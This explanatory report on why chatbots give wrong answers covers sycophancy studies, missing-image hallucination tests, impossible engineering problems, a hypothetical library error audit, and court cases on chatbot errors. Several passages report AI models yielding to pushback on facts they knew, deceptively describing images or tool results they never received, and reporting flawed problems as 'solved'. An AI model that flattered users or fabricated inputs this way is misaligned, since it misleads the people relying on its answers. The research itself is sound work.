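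Post-training that rewards agreeable answers is the usual explanation for why chatbots yield to users, but it can't be the only cause. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models from 10 families through their training, at 741 saved stages in all. In most of the models, the tendency to yield was present before post-training, which then raised or lowered it. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it rose sharply when developers added instruction-style text late in pretraining. Rewards for agreement may still make the problem worse.

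Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. After OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, it scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), sycophantic replies in early tests with real users were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

However, one confident sentence is a mild test. Tang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who believes the false premise and never concedes. After each reply, the simulated user picked one of 24 tactics and wrote a new one-sentence objection, for up to 25 replies. The researchers said a model had "collapsed" if it asserted the false premise as a general truth, without conditions. The table also counts failures to correct the premise in the first reply.

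| Model | First reply | Within 5 replies | Within 10 | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |

Even GPT-5.6 Terra, which did best, eventually abandoned the right answer on 63 of the 98 questions it had initially answered correctly. The models resisted stereotypes better, with collapse rates of 20% to 62% within 25 replies. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes agreement with a stereotype, while no comparable training teaches a model to stand by a fact.

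Few people argue with a chatbot about the same thing 24 times, so the figures for five replies are closer to ordinary use, though even those depend on an unusually skilled opponent. When the researchers used a fixed script of four objections instead, DeepSeek's collapse rate within five replies fell from 50% to 20%. Stock objections are easier to withstand than ones written in response to the model's last message, which may be why the Stanford retest found that models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged.

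Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88% of them, which is good enough to support the broad pattern but not small differences between models.

An operator can't solve the problem by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. DeepSeek collapsed on 91% to 93% of the questions at each of the four temperatures Tang and colleagues tried.

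### Giving way or taking in new information

Sometimes the user is right, as when a visitor tells a library's chatbot that a branch closed last month. A chatbot that never changes its answer when challenged is as unhelpful as one that always does.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model which adopts a user's false belief is revising its answer in light of new information, which is generally useful, but giving the user's word too much weight. They took exam questions that four GPT and Claude models had answered correctly and added a claim in favor of a tempting wrong option, keeping the claim the same but changing its supposed source.

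Experts, reference works and lookup tools changed the models' answers more often than users did. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, rather than the user, also made little difference. If they had only been trying to please the user, they should have gone back to the right answer when the user couldn't see it. Still, an unsupported claim moved the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

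Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had initially answered wrongly, and paired them with a suggestion of the right answer. Claude Opus 5 mostly kept its first answer whoever disagreed with it, even when that answer was wrong. It adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a reliable source, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus's lower rate with users therefore does not by itself show that it is less sycophantic.

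System prompts that warned against deferring to the user had a similar drawback. They also made models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. An operator who adds such a warning should check that the chatbot still follows the documents it is given.

The evidence from long arguments fits this account less well. Tang and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of models at the moment they collapsed on a false premise. The correct fact was still there in 83% of the cases they examined for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in 50% for Claude. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply left it out. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position 44% of the time, compared with 20% for faulty arguments and 22% for plain disagreement. An emotional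 appeal contains no information about traffic lights, so a model that was only weighing evidence would have no reason to respond to it most. (The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when a model was already wavering.)

Both accounts are probably right, but about different conversations. A single claim from a user can be weak evidence, but a tenth objection may add nothing new.

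Testing whether pushback makes a model abandon a correct answer requires a known right answer and a control without the pushback. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven models about 760,000 times, with and without the line in which the user pushes back. Suppose a model changes its answer in 30 of 100 replays with that line and in 10 of 100 without it. The pushback then accounts for 20 percentage points. The control is needed because some models change their answers a good deal without any pressure.

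The control doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 sums right, and each changes 20 answers after being asked "Are you sure?" If one corrects its 20 wrong answers and the other abandons 20 right ones, the first now scores 100 and the second 60. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without any written calculation.

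The effect of pushback also depends on its form. On moral questions, which had no official right answer, a user's fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changed answers by 38 points, while a mild challenge that offered no opinion raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, so an operator can't use a single "sycophancy score" to predict which model will resist pressure best. Both kinds had by far the largest effect on questions where the model's answers already varied from one try to the next.

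### Images that were never there

A user may ask what a chart shows but forget to attach it, or the upload may fail. OpenAI tested this by removing the images from a set of questions about charts. Its reasoning model o3 answered 87% of the questions as though the images were there.

The GPT-5 card suggests that models can learn such behavior in reinforcement learning, because a confident answer that fools the grader earns a high reward. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore built training tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, with missing inputs or broken tools, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The rate for missing images fell to 9%, and the rate of deceptive answers with a broken web browsing tool fell from 61% to 11%. The training helped less on a broader test of unanswerable questions, where GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared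 with 44% for o3.

The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives separate rates for prompts with strict format rules, such as "Only output an integer", and prompts with looser ones.

| Model | Looser rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 54% | 89% |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format instruction over admitting that the image was missing. That explains the gap between the two columns, but not the rise from 34% to 54% under the looser rules. OpenAI also found that deception of all kinds in ordinary use fell from 7.7% of GPT-5.1's replies to 1.6% of GPT-5.2's, so a model can become more honest overall while getting worse at handling a failed upload. A later model, GPT-5.4, may have regressed in a related way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that it was worse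 than GPT-5.2 at asking for information that might be missing in a set of health conversations.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories, from everyday photographs to medical scans. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions typical of tests of image understanding, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. These rates are far above OpenAI's 9% for GPT-5, perhaps because OpenAI had trained that model on requests with missing images and used a narrower test.

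The question often contains enough clues for a plausible answer. On six standard tests of image and video understanding, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they received no images. GPT-5.1's accuracy dropped when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so the models seem to respond differently when they are told an image is missing than when the question implies that there is one.

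The invented details can be dangerous. Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from medical images that they hadn't attached. It sometimes reported no abnormality or mentioned that there was no image, but it diagnosed some disease much more often. The diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A user whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could still receive a frightening diagnosis.

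Models also make up missing details when they operate other software. In Dora's example, a tool needs a person's first name, surname and age, but the user gives only the names. The model should ask for the age, but it may invent one. Of the changes Le Jeune and colleagues made to users' requests, leaving out a required detail lowered accuracy most. Berenstein found little progress on these tool tests by December 2025, except in Google's models, which had started from a low level.

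### Problems with no solution

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (October 2026), Yang and Wang tested requests that contain everything the model needs but can't be fulfilled. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair could be solved, and in the other a changed value or assumption made the situation physically impossible. Models had to end every reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed.

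In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm, which matches the gauge reading in the valid version. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the end 2.84 mm lower instead. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading and based its answer on it. Claude Fable 5.1 stated that the reading was inconsistent, solved the problem without it and reported "solved".

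Of the 14 models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of a separate set of 25 valid problems than GPT-5.5 did (19 versus 16), but it rejected far fewer of the flawed ones (7 versus 28).

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 flawed problems out of 90. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 of them then answered a corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Software that reads only the status would miss the flaw, although a person who reads the whole reply would learn about it and might find the corrected answer useful.

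The labels may be partly to blame, since "cannot solve" is an odd description of a reply that has just solved a corrected version of the problem. Yang and Wang later gave four models from one company the label "flawed" instead and asked them to name and explain the defect. Three of the models rejected significantly more of the flawed problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. One open model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 valid ones, and each time its only reason was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Operators who make a similar change should test it on ordinary requests as well as impossible ones.

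### Instructions to be brief

The best-known evidence on short answers comes from the original Phare tests. Le Jeune and colleagues gave 17 models either a neutral system prompt or one that asked for brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly". The request for brevity made 11 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 84% to 64%, according to PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way*, which took the figures from a chart that Giskard had published.

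Dora's explanation is that a correction takes more words than an error. "Italy" answers the question about French institutions in one word, whereas a good reply has to say that no such plan exists and perhaps explain where the story came from. A model limited to a few words can either give a false answer or appear unhelpful, and the models in these tests tended to give the false answer.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, and Berenstein's report on newer models doesn't compare brief and neutral prompts, so the 20-point drop is no guide to current chatbots. GPT-5.2's results with missing charts are more recent evidence of a similar problem, since a reply limited to an integer has no room for "there is no chart". Many operators ask for short answers to save money and time. They can test the effect by running the same false-premise questions with and without that instruction, and they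 can allow a longer reply whenever the question contains a mistake.

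## Tracing an error to the user, the model or the operator

A visitor asks a library's chatbot "When do you close on Sunday?" and it replies "5 p.m." The visitor arrives at the Eastside branch at 4:30 and finds the doors locked. The chatbot may have given the main library's hours because the question named no branch. It may also have copied the hours from an outdated document, or taken them from the wrong row of the right table. The log would show the same question and reply in each case, so staff have to repeat the question, changing one thing at a time, to find the cause.

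### Testing one wrong answer

Before tracing an error, staff need a copy of everything the model received: the system prompt, earlier messages, retrieved passages and uploaded files. They also need the model's version and settings, or they may test a different chatbot.

They should then confirm that the answer was wrong, using a reliable source that was current on the day the user asked. Some complaints are about correct answers, and graders also make mistakes, as they did in Sadi and colleagues' experiment. They should also split a long answer into separate claims, because one false claim may come from a bad document and another from the model.

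Four tests follow.

| Test | If the error goes away | If the error stays |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question unchanged | It was a rare slip, or something has changed since | It has a stable cause |
| Repair the question | The question contributed | The question is not the only cause |
| Try a second model | The first model contributed | Both models may share a bad document, a bad instruction or a false belief from training |
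| Repair the system prompt, documents or uploads | The operator's part contributed | If the question is also in order, the error comes from the model |

Each test needs several runs, say ten, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the original question produces the error in 3 runs out of 10. After a repair that does nothing, a single run would still have a 70% chance of being right. The chance of every run being right would be about 17% for five runs (0.7⁵) and about 3% for ten.

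Getting the same wrong answer in every unchanged run suggests a fixed cause, such as an outdated document or a common misconception. Wrong answers that differ between runs suggest that the model is guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for one person's birthday.

To repair the question, staff add the missing detail, correct the false premise or attach the missing file, and change nothing else. Whoever does this should not know the right answer, because they may otherwise do part of the model's work in the rewrite, as happened with some questions in Huang and colleagues' experiment. In the library case, the visitor can confirm which branch they meant, and the repaired question is "When does the Eastside branch close on Sunday?" Testing a version with new wording but no new information also helps. If that removes the error too, the missing detail probably wasn't the cause.

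The second model should get the same system prompt and documents as the first. If it answers correctly, something about the first model contributed to the error, as when DeepSeek-R1 correctly counted the Ds that DeepSeek-V3 had miscounted. But if both models give the same wrong answer, both may still be at fault, because many models have trained on much the same web pages and can repeat the same errors.

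For the last test, staff read the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the uploads. If they find a fault, they have to correct it and ask the question again, because an outdated document, for example, may have had no effect on this particular answer. If a file is missing, they also need the upload log, since the model receives the same input whether the user forgot to attach a chart or the upload failed.

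Reading these texts takes only a few minutes, so many operators will want to do it first. That's fine if they still run the other tests, but they may be tempted to stop once they find an outdated document.

### An invented audit of 100 errors

In a hypothetical audit, a library reviews 109 chatbot answers that users or staff have flagged as wrong. It finds that 9 were right, which leaves 100 errors.

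Staff repeat each question ten times, and 12 of the 100 errors never recur. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the other 88 recur every time.

Repairing the question removes 32 of the 88 errors. Staff give the remaining 56 repaired questions to a second model, which answers 21 correctly. The inspection shows that blaming the first model for those 21 errors and the library's documents for the other 35 would be wrong in 7 cases. In 2 of the 21, a page was out of date and the second model happened to ignore it. In 5 of the 35, the documents were fine and both models were wrong.

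Staff then correct the operator's documents and instructions and ask all 88 questions again in their original wording. This removes 35 errors, including 8 that a better question had also removed. Another 5 disappear only when staff also improve the question, and 24 errors remain.

| What removed the error | Errors | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Only a better question | 24 | User |
| Only better documents or instructions | 27 | Operator |
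| Either of these on its own | 8 | User and operator |
| Only both together | 5 | User and operator |
| Neither | 24 | Model |
| The error never came back | 12 | Unknown |

In 8 of the errors, the visitor didn't name a branch and the system prompt told the chatbot never to reply with a question. The visitor can fix these errors by naming the branch. The operator can also fix them by deleting the instruction, because the chatbot then asks which branch the visitor means.

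In the 5 cases that needed both repairs, the visitor didn't say which branch they meant and the hours on file were out of date. The chatbot gives old hours for the right branch if only the branch is added, and current hours for the wrong branch if only the file is updated. If staff had tried one repair at a time, neither would have worked and they would have blamed the model.

The users' questions contributed to 37 errors (24 + 8 + 5) and the operator's part to 40 (27 + 8 + 5). Another 24 came from the model, and 12 had an unknown cause. These counts add up to 113 instead of 100 because 13 errors have two causes and are counted twice. The library could make the total 100 only by assigning each of those 13 to one party, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

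The number of errors each repair would prevent is a more useful guide to what to fix. Better questions would prevent 32 errors, and better documents and instructions would prevent 35. Doing both would prevent 64 rather than 67, because 8 errors would be prevented by either repair alone and are counted twice in the sum, while 5 others need both repairs. The sample is too small to show whether users or the operator contributed to errors more often. The Wilson interval for 37 errors out of 100 runs from about 28% to 47%, which includes 40%.

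### Prompt Sensitivity and Model Variability

An audit like this could take staff days. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, propose a statistical method that needs only hallucination rates. They put the same questions to several models using several styles of prompt (the text a user gives the model) and define two measures.

Prompt Sensitivity describes one model across n styles of prompt:

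PS = (1/n) · Σ |Hᵢ − H̄|

Hᵢ is the model's hallucination rate with style i, and H̄ is its average rate over all the styles. PS is the average distance between Hᵢ and H̄. Suppose a model hallucinates on 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of questions in five styles. Its average rate is 30%, the distances are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 points, and PS is 12 points, or 0.12.

Model Variability describes one style of prompt across m models:

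MV = (1/m) · Σ |Hⱼ − H̄|

Hⱼ is now the rate of model j with that style, and H̄ is the average over the models. Anh-Hoang and colleagues take a high PS with a low MV as a sign that the prompts cause the hallucinations ("prompt-dominant"), and a low PS with a high MV as a sign that the model causes them ("model-dominant"). If both are high, they call the origin "mixed", and if both are low, they suspect random noise.

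The study tested five open models, all now old, with five styles of prompt: a plain question, a question after a few solved examples, a question with instructions to be concise and correct, a question with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a vague or misleading question, such as "Can you tell me more about the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva?" Vague or misleading prompts produced hallucinations 38.3% of the time, compared with 18.1% for step-by-step prompts.

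| Model | Overall hallucination rate | PS | MV | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 31.3% | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4% | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed |
| Gwen | 26.7% | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed |
| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2% | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |

The labels are not very reliable. The cutoff between high and low is the median score of the five models, 0.079 for PS and 0.057 for MV, both of which are Gwen's scores. A median cutoff means some models will nearly always count as "high", even if every score is tiny. Mistral is below both cutoffs, so its errors are noise by Anh-Hoang and colleagues' own rule, but they label the errors mixed.

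The MV column is also puzzling, because the formula gives one number per style of prompt but the table has one per model. The natural way to get a number for each model is to measure how far its rates are from the other models' average. A model could then score high by hallucinating less than the others, and DeepSeek has both the highest MV and the lowest hallucination rate.

They also propose a joint score, which is supposed to be positive when prompts and models amplify each other's errors. For each combination of model and prompt style, it multiplies the error rate minus the model's average by the error rate minus the style's average. When these products are averaged over all combinations, everything cancels except the square of the part that neither average explains. The score therefore can't be negative, and it is positive whether a combination makes errors more or less common than expected.

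The paper's results need caution because some of its statements and figures conflict. It includes figures for GPT-4 but lists the lack of GPT-4 testing among its limitations. It gives Llama 2's hallucination rate on the TruthfulQA benchmark as 27.8% in one table and 31.2% in another. It also explains why scores "change little" between prompting techniques, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 38.3% to 18.1%.

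Even with perfect data, the measures couldn't separate the causes of individual errors. Suppose one wording of 100 questions leads to errors on questions 1 to 30, and another wording leads to errors on questions 31 to 60. The error rate is 30% both times, so PS is zero, although all 60 errors depend on the wording. MV has a similar problem when models share a misconception. If every model repeats the myth that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, MV is low, and Anh-Hoang and colleagues would take the agreement as a sign that the prompt was to blame, even though there is nothing wrong with asking how long gum takes to digest.

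Clear prompts, as the paper defines them, could lower the hallucination rate because they let the model decline to answer, rather than because the question is clearer. A prompt gets a point for each of six features, including a stated role, an output format and a rule for what to do when unsure. The "specific" version of the question about the Swiss capital tells the model to answer "UNKNOWN" if it isn't sure.

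PS is still useful for choosing a model. If two models have the same average hallucination rate, the one with the lower PS is less affected by how users word their prompts. This use correctly treats PS as a property of the model. All five models got the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the differences in PS between them. Calling Llama 2's errors "prompt-dominant" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that users are at fault for a weakness in the model.

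### Whether the question can be to blame

The best evidence that a question can cause an error comes from Sadi and colleagues' paired questions. In 97 cases, a model answered the full question correctly and went wrong only when the researchers had removed the question's subject.

The opposing argument is that a confident guess is the model's fault, because a good model would have asked what the user meant or corrected the false premise. In the study of Indian mutual funds, the questions were equally vague for every model, yet two models always dealt with the missing detail and others often didn't. Kalai and colleagues add that models guess partly because right-or-wrong grading gives a request for clarification no more credit than a wrong answer.

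Accepting this argument would change the counts in the invented audit. Suppose staff also give the second model the original wording of the 32 questions that a repair had fixed, and it asks for the missing detail in 20 of them. A different model would then have prevented those 20 errors as well. The model's count would rise from 24 to 44 and the total from 113 to 133, although there are still 100 errors.

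Both sides are right about causes, since each describes a change that would have prevented the error. They disagree about which change it is fair to expect, and that seems to depend on whether the model could have noticed the problem. If the library has six branches and the chatbot has the hours of all six, "When do you close?" is plainly incomplete, and a model that picks a branch without saying so has made an avoidable mistake. But no model could tell that a user asking about a pension had mistyped their date of birth, so that error is the user's.

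Many errors are hard to trace to one party. Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They concede that such errors don't fit their definition, which is based only on the prompt and the response. What the user meant is "hidden context" that appears in neither, so the answer may be valid under that definition. They suggest extending the theory to include such context.

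Suppose 70% of the people who ask about phones mean cellphones and 30% mean landlines. A model that always assumes cellphones gives 30% of them the wrong kind of answer, and learning more about phones won't reduce that figure. To avoid these errors, the model has to ask which kind of phone they mean or cover both. The theorem about hallucination therefore can't establish who is to blame for such errors.

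Kalai and colleagues argue that errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whether or not it works by completing text. They therefore reject blaming hallucinations on badly chosen openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on", which the model has no valid way to complete. Their argument is convincing for facts that the model lacks, but it doesn't apply to the landline case, where only the user knew the missing information.

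When a question contains a false premise, both the user and the model can contribute errors to the answer. One user asked which country would send elite units to protect French institutions, which presupposed that some country would. The model then invented the code name "Colère", the confidential agreement and the citation of *Le Monde*. Correcting the premise would have removed all of these details, so the repair test labels the whole answer user-induced, which understates the model's role. An auditor who splits the answer into claims can record both causes.

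Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, take a third view, that an error is "co-constructed" by the model's plausible text and the reader's shortcuts. In three rounds of tests, people rated answers from several anonymized chatbots and often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on how an answer looked and missed errors in well-written answers.

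On this account, people contribute by accepting the answer, not by how they asked the question. This explains well how a false statement becomes a false belief. But the statement was false before anyone read it, so it seems clearer to record the error and its acceptance separately, and courts have had to consider both.

### Who has to answer for the error

Finding a cause of an error means finding a change that would have prevented it. Responsibility depends on who had a duty to prevent or correct the error, and a court may be able to decide that without knowing the cause.

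A clear example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund in time. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

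Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether a static page or a chatbot provides it. The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees. (The damages seem to be C$10 too low, because the tribunal added up the two fares incorrectly.)

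The Air Canada decision doesn't establish that the chatbot hallucinated, though people often cite it as an example of hallucination. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, or the chatbot may have repeated old text that a person wrote. The tribunal didn't need to know which, because the airline was responsible for the statement either way.

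A German ruling goes further, because it requires no fault. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich considered the AI-written overviews that Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the overview answered yes and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to companies that, on the evidence before the court, had no connection to the publisher.

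The court issued a preliminary injunction against most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the text had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. The publisher couldn't have sued the owners of the linked pages over the false connection, since they had never claimed it.

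Google argued that users can check the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a reader's chance to check a statement doesn't normally free whoever made it from liability. It added that the overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

The case would be hard to sort with the repair test. The question probably contributed, because the word "scam" invited a damaging answer. But by the publisher's undisputed account, Google's own autocomplete had suggested that word. The retrieved page was about another company, and the model merged the two companies. The court set all this aside and held that the answer, not the search terms, was at issue.

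The ruling gives other operators limited guidance because it comes from a court of first instance in preliminary proceedings. The court reasoned partly that only Google controls the algorithms behind the overviews, which applies less well to an operator that rents a model from another company. The court also considered whether the duty to check might begin only when someone complains. It didn't have to decide, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's form, and Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources. An operator that ignores complaints is therefore in a weak position whether or not the duty depends on a complaint.

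When lawyers file documents that cite invented cases, the user bears the consequences. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases* that lists court decisions dealing with such filings. He says he includes a case only if a court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, though he makes a few exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI.

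The database had 1,455 cases in May 2026. The legal technology company Vaquill reports that the database's own page listed 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. That is an increase of 50% in about five months. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

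Like the counts of invented references in research papers, these totals don't measure how often chatbots make such errors. They also depend on how many opponents and judges check the citations and how long courts take to write their decisions.

Some of the penalties are severe. An Ontario lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator C$31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), which quotes an expert as saying that no Canadian court or tribunal had ordered more. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of an attorney's false citations and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose filing in a murder appeal contained police testimony that ChatGPT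 had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

In an audit, many of these errors would probably count as model-originated. A lawyer can ask a complete and sensible question about the law and still get a case that doesn't exist. Courts penalize the lawyer anyway for filing the answer without checking it, because a lawyer has a duty to the court to check that a cited case exists. Moffatt also relied on a chatbot without checking, but won because a customer may reasonably trust an airline's website.

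## Clarifying and rewriting the question

A customer writes to an online shop's chatbot: "I got a kettle from you a while ago and it's not right, so since I have 60 days can I send it back and when do I get my money?" The message leaves out which kettle this is, when it arrived, and whether "not right" means broken or too small. The customer may also be wrong about the 60 days. Errors that start this way are user-induced. The customer can prevent them by writing a better question, but the chatbot can also prevent them by dealing with the gaps before it answers.

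### What the user can do

| Step | First version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Name the thing | "a kettle" | a Kestrel K2 kettle |
| Give the place and date | "a while ago" | from the UK website, delivered on 3 November 2026 |
| State the purpose | "it's not right" | it works but is too small, and the customer wants a refund |
| Drop unverified assumptions | "since I have 60 days" | "What is the last day I can send it back?" |
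| Split compound questions | return and refund in one sentence | the refund date in a separate message |
| Allow "I don't know" | nothing | "If you can't find a rule for used kettles, please say so." |

The customer now writes: "I bought a Kestrel K2 kettle from your UK website, and it arrived on 3 November 2026. It works, but it's too small and I'd like a refund. I've used it once. What is the last day I can send it back? If you can't find a rule for used kettles, please say so." After the chatbot replies, the customer asks how long the refund will take.

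The evidence is strongest for the first step. When Sadi and colleagues removed the person or thing a question was about, the share of right answers fell from 60% to 32%. The evidence for adding a place and date is less direct. Huang and colleagues found that filling in missing details raised scores, but the model that rewrote the questions was given the answers and added several kinds of detail at once.

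Stating a purpose is only weakly associated with fewer hallucinations. Watson and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.85 for questions with a clear intention, which would lower a 30% risk of hallucination to about 27%. Questions with and without a clear intention differed too much in other ways for a fair comparison.

In the same study, taking something for granted in a question barely raised the risk (an odds ratio of 1.06), probably because most of what people take for granted is true. Unverified assumptions are still worth dropping because some are false, and models are worse at correcting a falsehood when the question presupposes it. Asking how many days the policy allows, instead of assuming a number, avoids the problem.

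Splitting a question into separate ones is plausible advice, but little evidence supports it. Nested clauses were associated with more errors in Watson and colleagues' data, but that study didn't test whether splitting questions helped. In *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o simplified questions by removing nested clauses and other complex syntax, and accuracy barely changed, from 68.1% to 68.2%. Asking each part separately does at least make it obvious when the chatbot has skipped one.

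The closest evidence for the last step, inviting the model to decline, comes from the opposite instruction. GPT-5-mini gave far more wrong answers when told to guess, so such instructions can matter a great deal. But it already declined most of the questions without being invited to, so an invitation might have added little.

None of these studies tested the six steps together, and most customers won't follow them. People find it hard to notice what they have left out. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) asked 76 people to describe a picture so that an image generator could reproduce it. The picture stayed in front of them and their first descriptions had a median length of 74 words, but they still left out details that mattered.

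### Asking, rewriting or assuming

Suppose a shop allows 30 days for returning online orders and 14 days for store purchases, and a customer asks its chatbot, "How long do I have to return a kettle?" The chatbot could ask where the customer bought it. Or the software could silently rewrite the question as one about a kettle bought online, in which case the customer sees only "30 days". A third option is to state the assumption in the answer: "If you bought it online, you have 30 days."

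Asking a clarifying question takes up the customer's time, and some customers will leave instead of replying. Stating an assumption is quicker, but it only works if the customer reads it and notices when it is wrong. If the chatbot rewrites the question without showing the new version, the customer can't catch a wrong assumption in it.

One way to choose is to estimate what a question is worth. In the rule proposed by *Value of Information* (2026), a system considers the possible replies to each question it could ask and calculates:

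net value of asking = expected value of answering after the reply − expected value of answering now − cost of the question

It asks the question with the highest net value, or answers immediately if no question has a value above zero.

Suppose 80% of the people who ask about returns bought online, and the shop considers one wrong answer as bad as ten extra questions. Answering "30 days" every time is wrong for 20% of customers, which is as bad as asking every customer two extra questions. The chatbot should therefore ask each customer one question first, provided everyone replies and it then gets the answer right. If 95% bought online, answering directly is only as bad as half a question per customer, and asking is no longer worthwhile.

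The chatbot could also give both periods: "30 days if you bought it online, 14 if you bought it in a store." With two short answers, this is probably the best reply, since it needs no second message and doesn't mislead anyone. It would work badly with twelve possible answers, or over the phone.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares clarification policies using Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The questions were about financial documents the model could read, and another copy of the model played the user. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

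| Policy | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Always ask first | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| Always give several readings | 54.6% | 63.3% |
| Trained to choose | 65.7% | 79.5% |

Always asking a clarifying question raised F1 by about 10.4 points on ambiguous questions and lowered it by 2.7 on clear ones. On these figures, it raises the average score only if more than about 20% of questions are ambiguous. If the operator counts each clarifying question as a loss of two F1 points, the threshold rises to about 36%. An operator can estimate the share of ambiguous questions from a sample of its logs.

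The trained model did best because it asked for clarification selectively, on 43% of the ambiguous questions and 21% of the clear ones. Part of its lead also came from learning the expected form of an answer. A version trained only on direct answers scored 57.6% and 72.6%.

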